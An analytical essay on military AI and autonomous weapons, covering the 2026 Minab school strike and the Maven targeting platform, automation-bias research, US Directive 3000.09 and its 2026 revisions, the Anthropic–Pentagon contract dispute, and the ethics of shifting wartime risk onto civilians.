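On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The attack was planned against a building, and no public evidence suggests that anyone had predicted an attack from it. The case is relevant here because a wrong label passed through AI-assisted planning without anyone correcting it.

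The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images show that new walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. U.S. military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

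Staff then entered the site into the Maven targeting platform along with other possible targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Maven helped cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

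Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners had chosen not to involve it. The officials did not know whether such a review would have raised doubts about the school.

If the officials' account is right, people had misclassified the school before Maven received the record, so AI did not cause the original mistake. The officials did blame some staff for relying too much on AI. No public information shows how the site got onto the list of recommended targets, or whether software or a person ranked it.

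In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found that American forces had failed to properly verify the intelligence they relied on, which placed a senior Iranian commander at the site. The Pentagon officials instead emphasized the site's outdated classification. Both explanations could be true, since a report of a commander would seem more believable at a supposed military base.

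Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article on the anti-war website Antiwar.com, writes that the mission found the school was an intentional target. The passages he quotes make the narrower claim that American forces deliberately aimed at the building and were reckless about whether it was civilian, which is different from knowing it was a school.

The Pentagon has not published its own findings on the Iran school strike. In October 2026 its officials planned to hold back the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

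### Do people correct the machine?

The safety of software that suggests targets depends on whether reviewers notice its mistakes. Wood and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which experiments have found in both laypeople and professionals.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, published by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in 2024, reports the experiments that come closest to a decision to kill. In two experiments, 558 people saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemy or civilian. They then tried to recall whether one of the images showed an enemy, heard a robot's opinion, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they changed their minds in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about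 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, the same as guessing.

The participants were not soldiers and had no second source to consult. Following advice is also sensible if the adviser is usually right. A person who is right 70% of the time would do better on average by always following a machine that is right 90% of the time. But, worryingly, participants could not tell that the advice was worthless, so they would probably also have missed the errors in a list that was 90% correct.

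Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a larger sample in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Brief training might therefore make some reviewers more trusting without making them better at finding errors.

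A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues suggests that expertise is not enough to guard against faulty AI advice either. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed training in AI diagnosed written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into some of the advice. Those doctors averaged about 73% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others. The sample was small and the task was medical, but the doctors had more relevant training than most people in the laboratory experiments.

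Even good reviewers would leave many mistakes in a long list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software nominates 1,000 people and 100 of them are civilians. If reviewers catch half of the civilians and wrongly reject 5% of the fighters, they approve 855 fighters and 50 civilians. Civilians then make up about 5.5% of the list, down from 10%. If the reviewers approve everyone, the share stays at 10%, though a human has now approved every mistake.

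### Sentry guns

A sentry gun watches a fixed area and, in some designs, can fire at a person without an officer's approval. In 2006 the South Korean company Samsung Techwin presented the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for use along the border with North Korea. It can detect people and demand a password from them. Accounts differ on whether it could also fire by itself, though the manufacturer said a person had to approve the shot. Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, told the BBC in 2015 that it had first built its Super aEgis II gun to fire automatically. Its customers asked for safeguards, so an operator now has to enter a password before the gun can shoot. Israel's guns along the Gaza border fence also have remote operators.

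The zone between the two Koreas is about the most favourable place for such a weapon, because almost nobody is allowed to enter it. The gun's designers can treat a person's location as evidence of hostility and don't need the software to recognize a fighter. But North Koreans occasionally cross the zone to defect, and some of them are soldiers in uniform. The gun's sensors may not be able to distinguish a defector from an infiltrator until he responds to the challenge. Treating location as evidence of hostility would be much more dangerous at the Gaza fence, where farmers and protesters may also come close.

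### Drones in Libya and Ukraine

Drones can extend automated attacks far beyond a fixed zone. In 2021 the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020. It listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that dives at its target and explodes, among the weapons involved. The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

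Some news outlets, but not the panel, described this as the first time an autonomous weapon had killed people. The panel gave no evidence that a Kargu-2 had chosen a human target by itself or killed anyone, and the manufacturer maintained that an operator has to select the target. The report does support the claim that drones capable of attacking autonomously may have reached the battlefield by 2020. Nobody could have called off a drone that attacked without a link, even if a fleeing man had dropped his rifle.

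The evidence from Ukraine is much better, but most of it concerns a more limited kind of autonomy. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot during the final approach. Manufacturers have responded with software for what Wood and colleagues call "last mile" targeting. The pilot finds a vehicle or soldier on the video feed and locks on, and the software follows that image until impact. The drone is still semi-autonomous under the American categories, but the pilot may no longer be able to stop it if a civilian appears or the soldier surrenders.

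The military benefit is large. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. A drone that stays on target may also be less likely to crash into something else, though the hit rate doesn't show whether the pilot picked the right target.

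A few drones may go further. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its Scout drone could recognize 64 types of Russian military object and had carried out some attacks without human oversight. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do, and Ukraine has a reason to publicize Russian weapons. Neither Saker nor the agency gave figures showing how often these drones hit the wrong target.

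### Could machines spare civilians?

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* offers a strong argument that they could. The paper describes a hypothetical enemy command post in a city, with soldiers and five to ten civilians inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognizes uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians by mistake, perhaps because it takes a mop for a rifle. The paper concludes that if the bomb would be lawful, the attacker should have to use the drone instead, since the law requires feasible steps to reduce civilian harm.

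Critics can object that the drone singles out a cleaner and shoots her, whereas the bomb kills her only because she is near a lawful target. The author replies that the attacker aims at the command post in both cases, and that a bomb can't distinguish between people. It would be hard to persuade the cleaner to prefer the bomb. On this argument, the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would sometimes lead to more civilian deaths.

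The conclusion assumes that the attacker would otherwise use the bomb. If the attacker could wait until the cleaners go home, the drone may not be the most careful choice. A more discriminating weapon can also make more attacks acceptable, and three drone raids that each kill four civilians kill more people than one bomb that kills ten. The example also assumes that the attacker knows the drone's error rate inside that building, but nobody has published such a rate for a real weapon of this kind.

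Machines might also be able to hold fire for longer than frightened soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that they can, because they have no lives to protect. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it to look for an innocent explanation, which the people who followed a car around Kabul for eight hours failed to do.

Software may be able to help with that search. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that, after the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or whether any would have led to a strike on civilians. This use of AI has a clear advantage over using it to add names to a list, because a false alarm from the checking software usually takes up some of an analyst's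 time and doesn't put anyone in danger.

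## What does national policy let weapons do on their own, and how has that changed?

US policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. It covers how the military designs, tests, approves and uses weapons with autonomous functions. It sets no standard for acting on predicted threats, so operators still depend on their rules of engagement, including the rule on hostile intent. The directive affects mistakes mainly through its requirements for who reviews a weapon before a unit can use it.

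A change in policy can lower the certainty a weapon needs before it fires, change who reviews the weapon, or make the same reviewers work faster. Most of the American changes in 2026 were meant to speed up review, though some also affected the reviewers.

### The human-judgment clause

Both editions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A ship's gun with a manual and an automatic mode can probably meet this design requirement even if the crew leaves it in automatic, because the crew chose the mode.

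The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, this judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A commander who sends a drone to search an area for an hour has exercised judgment in this sense, even without knowing what the drone will hit.

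This flexibility makes sense because a sailor facing 20 missiles has far less time to check than an officer planning to bomb a building. But the clause also does not specify what the person has to judge, so it is hard to show that any particular weapon violates it.

### Testing

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive called for tests that would "ensure" a weapon worked as expected against an enemy who adapts. The 2023 edition replaced "ensure" with "sufficient confidence". This is more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will perform in war, but somebody now has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The directive gives no figures, but the department gave its research chief the job of overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions.

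Other changes made the testing rules stricter. The 2012 edition required a weapon to finish an attack within the time its commander intended, or to stop or request operator input. The 2023 edition also requires it to stay within the intended area and other operating conditions. These limits leave fewer chances for a false alarm.

The department must also watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. For example, the Air Force's target-recognition program was mostly wrong on images from a new sensor, yet its confidence stayed high.

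### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. In 2012 these were the under secretaries for policy and acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In 2023 the vice chairman replaced the chairman, and the under secretary for research and engineering replaced the under secretary for acquisition in the first review. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

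The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the military urgently needs the weapon. Congress's defence act for 2026 requires the department to report any such waiver. An earlier act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 to the defence committees on approved and deployed autonomous weapons.

The public knows very little about how strict the senior review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The review may have deterred people from submitting weak proposals, or officials may have found ways to avoid it.

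One legitimate way to avoid it is to qualify for an exemption. Operator-supervised weapons don't need senior review if they provide local defence against attempted "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave very little time or involve very many incoming weapons. They still need the ordinary approvals for military equipment. The exemption grew in 2023:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
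| Bases with people in them | Exempt | Exempt, even if the weapon is somewhere else |
| Crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft | Exempt if the weapon is on board | Exempt if the weapon is on board or connected by a network |
| Deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt |
| What the weapon may select | Targets other than people | Equipment ("materiel targets") |

The new exemption for uncrewed vehicles is the most questionable, because its text does not require the attack to be time-critical or saturating. If a weapon fails to protect an uncrewed boat, the immediate loss is only the boat. Under the threshold formula, a weapon should be more certain before it fires when failing to fire would do less harm, but the directive does not require any extra certainty for this exemption. Defenders of the exemption could reply that an uncrewed boat may be protecting sailors, who would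 be endangered by its loss.

The limit to materiel targets also protects fewer people than it may appear to, because a fighter or an airliner seems to count as materiel even with people inside. The exemption therefore doesn't distinguish missiles from aircraft, which the Patriot crews and their software failed to tell apart in 2003.

Reactions to the 2023 edition differed. Garamone's official article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), emphasized that the core of the policy had not changed. Experts in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) thought the clearer process would encourage developers, since the directive still did not forbid autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the department was serious about having a process but called the result inadequate. These views are compatible, because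 a careful review process can also give developers a way to get weapons approved.

### Is a human always in the loop?

In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. The directive requires neither. Its exemptions cover weapons that a human only supervises ("on the loop"), and other autonomous weapons are allowed if the senior officials approve them.

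The official may still have described current practice accurately if not counting Phalanx or Patriot as "AI technologies", or their interceptions as "critical operational decisions". But no rule requires this practice, so it could end without any change to the rules.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The military could move that operator from in the loop to on the loop by changing its procedures, without building a new drone. The directive partly guards against this by requiring senior review of any weapon with an intended autonomous mode,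 even if it also has a semi-autonomous one.

A weapon can also move from one category to the other during a mission. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person selected or are now selecting targets themselves. A definition could settle this by limiting the time or area for which the original selection remains valid.

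The directive leaves a larger gap for software that only recommends targets. It applies only to weapons, so it seems not to cover a program like Maven. The senior officials who must approve an autonomous drone therefore do not have to approve the software that suggests where a pilot should drop a bomb.

### The orders of 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy to become an "AI-first" force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The strategy prioritized faster adoption and directed officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services, which led to a dispute with suppliers that wanted narrower terms.

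The next change was to the military's targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack. Officials approved a new version in April without announcing it, and Bloomberg reported its contents in June. A chapter on the future describes a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

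The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war and their rules of engagement, and adds material on reducing civilian harm. The new chapter's prediction about future systems does not authorize anyone to field one, so the chapter does not by itself change any firing threshold or reviewer. But it makes the official assurance about humans in the loop sound more like a description of current practice than a promise about the future.

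In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump then gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year afterwards. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". A weapon with a human on the loop could meet that definition, so meeting it does not guarantee that a person will approve each target.

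Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, questioned the short deadline. In a letter described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to accidents involving American troops, allies and civilians in countries that host US bases. Those countries might then restrict the bases or close their airspace. Gallego argued that this gives an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. By his argument, even an army that cares little about foreign civilians has a reason to prevent these accidents, because it would lose its bases.

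The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the department had not published a revised directive by early December 2026. It may have missed the deadline or revised the text privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so Congress should learn of a revision even if the public does not. Until a new text appears, the 2023 edition is the best public guide to the rules. It is too early to say whether the department has weakened the review or kept it.

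### Treating delay as a risk

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September to speed up the approval and use of counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the necessary information. A military service may not repeat a safety review for the same weapon and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while they finish the longer-term documentation.

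Existing rules on operational use still apply under the memorandum, according to the department's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The memorandum therefore does not let a crew shoot down a drone on weaker evidence than before.

But it does put pressure on the people who approve the weapons. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a version dated 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The published accounts describe no matching record for approvals that later lead to an accident. Officials who have to justify every refusal but not every bad approval will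 tend to accept weaker evidence that a weapon is safe. Hegseth has in effect lowered the threshold for approving a weapon without changing the threshold for firing it.

The case for the memorandum is still fairly strong. Unauthorized drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and safety doesn't rise in proportion to the number of times the same jammer is reviewed. If one service has already tested the jammer properly, waiting months for another test may leave a base unprotected for no benefit.

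Sharing test results is riskier when the surroundings differ. A laser that is safe at a remote desert base may endanger airliners near a city, as officials feared at El Paso in February. The safety of sharing results therefore depends largely on whether reviewers treat busier airspace as a "material change" that creates new risk.

The November version also rerouted completed legal reviews, which had gone to a deputy general counsel responsible for large weapons programmes. They now go to the general counsel's office through the counter-drone task force's own legal adviser. The task force exists to get these weapons into use, so its adviser may feel pressure to agree, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

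### Who does the checking?

Faster approval is safer if the department has enough people to spot problems. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon office that promotes responsible AI. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the office had only three of its ten authorized posts filled in February. By April, it had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

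These gaps matter because the 2023 directive requires the AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan. The directive's wording has not changed, but developers and testers have less guidance because the plan is unfinished.

The GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six had found risks in using the projects in the field. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Ten is a small sample of the department's more than 300 AI projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and not all of them are weapons, but the answers are still useful evidence that problems exist. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed to address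 the staffing and give the council a formal charter, although officials had earlier told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a restructuring.

The department is meanwhile planning a much larger organization to speed up the use of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to help the military build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers.

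The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside the command would probably understand the weapons better and work faster. But they would answer to a commander whose success depends on fielding those weapons, which is a good reason to keep some outside testers.

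### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried to limit military uses through its contract with the Pentagon and refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute became public in February 2026, when Hegseth demanded that the company permit all lawful uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for defence, but argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for them. He offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable. His argument has force because a developer may know about weaknesses its customer has not found. For instance, if a model is overconfident about unfamiliar images, a commander may learn of it only after the weapon has hit the wrong people.

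The Pentagon replied that it did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Voters can remove a president and courts can try an officer, but neither the public nor the armed forces choose a company's executives. A supplier and the military could also disagree about the supplier's terms in the middle of a battle, when soldiers might die for lack of a tool.

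The two sides disagreed less about the present use of autonomous weapons than about who should make the final decisions about them. After Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

The first court rulings favored different sides. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which would violate the constitutional right to free speech. She also noted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude if it disliked the terms. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different law while that case continued. It gave more weight to the military's control over its suppliers during a war than to the company's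 financial losses. Neither ruling decided whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon, or whether contracts are a good place to set limits on its use.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in late February and published a clause that bars the use of its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause may forbid much less than Anthropic's limit, though it sounds similar, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but doesn't generally require human control. OpenAI also said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a looser directive should not automatically loosen the contract.

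In NSPM-11, Trump applied the government's side of the argument to every supplier. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

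This protects troops from losing a tool without warning, but it also means a company that discovers a dangerous flaw must persuade the government before it can switch the system off or repair it. Since weapons with the same software can all make the same mistake, a slow answer could do serious harm. The rule would be safer if it gave the government a deadline to respond, like the 30 days Hegseth gave officials to answer requests for counter-drone weapons.

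Contracts seem to be weak protection, because a limit binds only one supplier and the Pentagon can buy from another. But a company's warning about its own error rates is valuable evidence, and reviewers could demand such evidence from every supplier without giving any of them a veto.

### Writing human judgment into law

Congress could replace the flexible standard with a statute, which a defence secretary could not rewrite alone. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill people without human authorization.

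Such a law would help only if it made clear what a person has to authorize. A commander who releases a drone to look for enemy vehicles has in one sense authorized an attack, but an officer who confirms each vehicle has authorized something much more specific. The law could require approval of every target, of a defined group, or of a type of target within a certain area and time. Approval of every target would give civilians the most protection from a faulty match, if the reviewer had time to look. But it would be unworkable for a crew defending a ship against many missiles, so the law would need an exception for missile defence and a careful definition of a missile.

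Such limits may soon have more political support. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will control the defence committees from January. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some congressional Democrats feared the administration would use the revision of the directive to weaken safety rules and human involvement. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

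### Other countries

Britain's policy is close to the American one. In 2022 its defence ministry rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so the phrase is almost as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". But Britain presents human involvement as a minimum that every weapon must meet, while the American clause is a requirement for how weapons are designed.

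In 2021 NATO adopted principles for military AI, including lawfulness, reliability, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Each member decides which weapons to approve, so two allies that accept these principles can set different limits on what the same gun may do on its own, just as allied soldiers in Afghanistan had different rules of self-defence.

China distinguishes between acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, it described the unacceptable kind as lethal, free of human involvement throughout its operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the category covers only weapons that hardly any army would want. A drone that chose its own human targets could fall outside it because someone could recall the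 drone. China has not published a detailed review process comparable to Directive 3000.09.

Russia argues that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how to keep control over its weapons. Israel also opposes a new ban and says that people remain responsible for decisions to use force. Israel has not published a directive that outsiders could compare with the conflicting accounts of Lavender.

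The lack of public rules in China and Russia is part of the American case for moving faster. NSPM-11 accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and Pentagon officials have said that rivals' progress may compel the United States to develop such weapons too. This is a serious argument for faster interceptors, because a defender who takes ten seconds to approve a shot may fail to stop a missile that arrives in five. It is a weaker argument for reducing the review of new weapons, because that review takes place long before any launch.

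## How much risk may a force shift onto civilians to protect its own people?

None of these national policies sets a limit on how much danger soldiers must accept to avoid killing a civilian by mistake. Philosophers have argued about that limit for decades, mostly with infantry and bomber pilots in mind. The argument intensified in the 1990s, when Western armies began to win wars with very few losses of their own.

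Shaw (2004), in *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq*, calls the wars in Kosovo and Afghanistan "risk-transfer" wars. NATO lost nobody to enemy fire in its 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, which by his estimate killed about 500 civilians. In the first three months of the war in Afghanistan, the enemy killed one American, a CIA officer, while American bombs killed at least 1,000 civilians. Shaw accepts that Western forces did not aim at civilians and killed far fewer of them than in Vietnam. But he calls the transfer of risk to civilians "deliberate and systematic" because governments chose long-range and high-altitude bombing to keep their own people safe, knowing that it would lead to repeated "small massacres".

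The death counts alone don't prove that a force shifted risk onto civilians, because a well-armoured force will usually lose fewer people than the civilians around it, whatever tactics it uses. To show a transfer, Shaw needs to identify an alternative tactic that would have killed fewer civilians and more soldiers. Kosovo is his best case, because NATO pilots flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire. The military ethicist Martin Cook, quoted in Olsthoorn's *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022), thought the bombing would have been more precise from a lower altitude. But we can't infer from this how many of the 500 civilians would have lived, or how many pilots would have died.

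### Walzer's revision of double effect

The doctrine of double effect, from Catholic moral theology, allows soldiers to attack a military target even if they foresee civilian deaths, as long as they don't intend those deaths and the deaths are not out of proportion to the target's value. The American philosopher Michael Walzer thought this was too easy to satisfy, since a pilot could intend no harm to civilians and still bomb in the same way. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he added the requirement that soldiers try to reduce the harm they foresee and accept some risk to themselves in doing so.

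Walzer's example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case German soldiers were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, even though any Germans inside might come out shooting. According to Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, Walzer thought Richards was simply fighting well, as we expect soldiers to do, rather than being heroic.

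Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit later wrote that soldiers need not take suicidal risks, or risks that make the mission impossibly difficult. Shaw calls Walzer's limit an "escape clause", which he thinks makes little sense when soldiers are hardly in danger. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) instead criticizes the traditional view for giving soldiers' lives too little weight. It argues that if soldiers must accept extra risk right up to the point where the mission fails, their survival matters only as a means to finishing the mission.

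### A patrol and a suspicious car

Richards did not know whether the people in the cellar were soldiers or civilians, and troops at a roadside often have the same problem. Suppose a patrol sees an approaching car that is 20% likely to be a bomb. The patrol can fire now and kill the driver, or wait for clearer evidence. If it waits and the car is a bomb, there is a 50% chance that one soldier will die.

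With these invented numbers, 80 of every 100 such cars are harmless. If the patrol always fires at once, it kills 80 innocent drivers and loses no soldiers. If it always waits, it loses 10 soldiers and kills no innocent drivers.

The older doctrine of double effect might allow the patrol to fire if it sincerely meant only to stop a bomb and thought the soldiers' safety was worth the danger to the driver. Walzer would expect the patrol to do more, such as give another warning as the car approaches. The patrol must keep waiting only if a 10% chance of losing a soldier is a reasonable risk for it to accept, and Walzer gives no figure for how much risk is reasonable.

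### The case for protecting the soldier

In 2005, the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, a general who later headed Israeli military intelligence, published a doctrine for fighting terrorism. They ranked the safety of a state's soldiers below that of its own civilians but above that of foreign civilians outside the state's "effective control". Civilians in territory the army occupies also rank above the soldiers, because the state has taken responsibility for them.

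Kasher and Yadlin's main argument in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016) is that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, so the state still has a duty to protect his life. They imagine a soldier asking what justifies the danger he is being sent into. The state can answer that the mission protects his fellow citizens. They think it has no convincing answer if he asks why he should face additional danger to spare the neighbours of terrorists, in a place the state does not control, after those neighbours have been warned. The question is especially pressing for conscripts, but they think volunteers also have the right to ask it.

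They also deny that soldiers are always safer than the civilians around them, since the enemy aims at soldiers and lays mines for them, while civilians can often leave after a warning. They place the main responsibility for civilian deaths on fighters who hide among civilians.

Kasher and Yadlin deny that they want soldiers to take no risks. They argue that ground combat is dangerous anyway, and that their doctrine requires efforts to reduce civilian harm, such as the more than 150,000 warning calls Israel made during its 2008–09 operation in Gaza. They also object that Walzer's demand for "some risk" is too vague because it would make soldiers' lives depend on each commander's personal values. The objection is fair, but their own distinction between "justified" and "excessive" risk is no more precise. Walzer (2016) replied that they count any risk beyond what the mission itself requires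 as excessive, and that their position on that additional risk is therefore "zero".

Their answer for the patrol depends on who controls the road. In a town the army governs, the driver's safety ranks above the soldiers', so the patrol should wait. On a road the army doesn't control, a patrol that has given its warnings could probably fire at the same car.

Kasher and Yadlin's doctrine also has rules for uncertain intelligence. The graver a threat is, the lower the probability at which an army may treat it as certain. If the probability is low or unknown, officers should choose the option whose worst outcome is less bad. For the patrol, the worst outcome of waiting is a dead soldier and the worst outcome of firing is a dead driver. In territory the state doesn't control, the doctrine ranks the soldier above the driver, so this rule seems to favour firing even if there is only a 1% chance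 that the car is a bomb. Kasher and Yadlin would probably resist that conclusion, because they also require proportionality, and reliable and convincing evidence before an army treats someone as a terrorist. But then only the evidence requirement protects the driver, and the rule about worst outcomes conflicts with it.

### Does it matter whose civilians they are?

Margalit and Walzer test the ranking with an imagined case in which Hezbollah fighters have captured a kibbutz, an Israeli communal village. The hostages are first Israelis, then American Jews who came to support Israel, then American protesters who oppose its policies, and finally Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as human shields. The fighters and the danger are the same each time. Margalit and Walzer argue that if Israeli soldiers must take a certain risk to avoid killing the Israelis, they must take the same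 risk to avoid killing the Lebanese.

In a 2009 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin called this a straw man. They argued that because the kibbutz is in Israel, it is under Israel's effective control and calls for a police operation. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army does not control a place it has to fight its way into. This seems right, and it makes effective control an awkward test for the patrol as well, since the driver is equally innocent on any stretch of road.

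Margalit and Walzer accept that a state owes its citizens some things it doesn't owe foreigners. In a later exchange with Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, they agreed that the United States must provide health care for Americans but not for Afghans. A state may also send soldiers on a dangerous rescue for its own citizens without promising the same to others. But in their view, nationality stops mattering when the soldiers themselves are putting civilians in danger.

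They also doubt that warnings are enough. In Vietnam, American forces told civilians to leave certain areas and then treated the areas as free-fire zones. Some people stayed because they were old or sick, were caring for relatives, feared looters or had nowhere to go. Drivers who miss a soldier's signal at a checkpoint are in a similar position.

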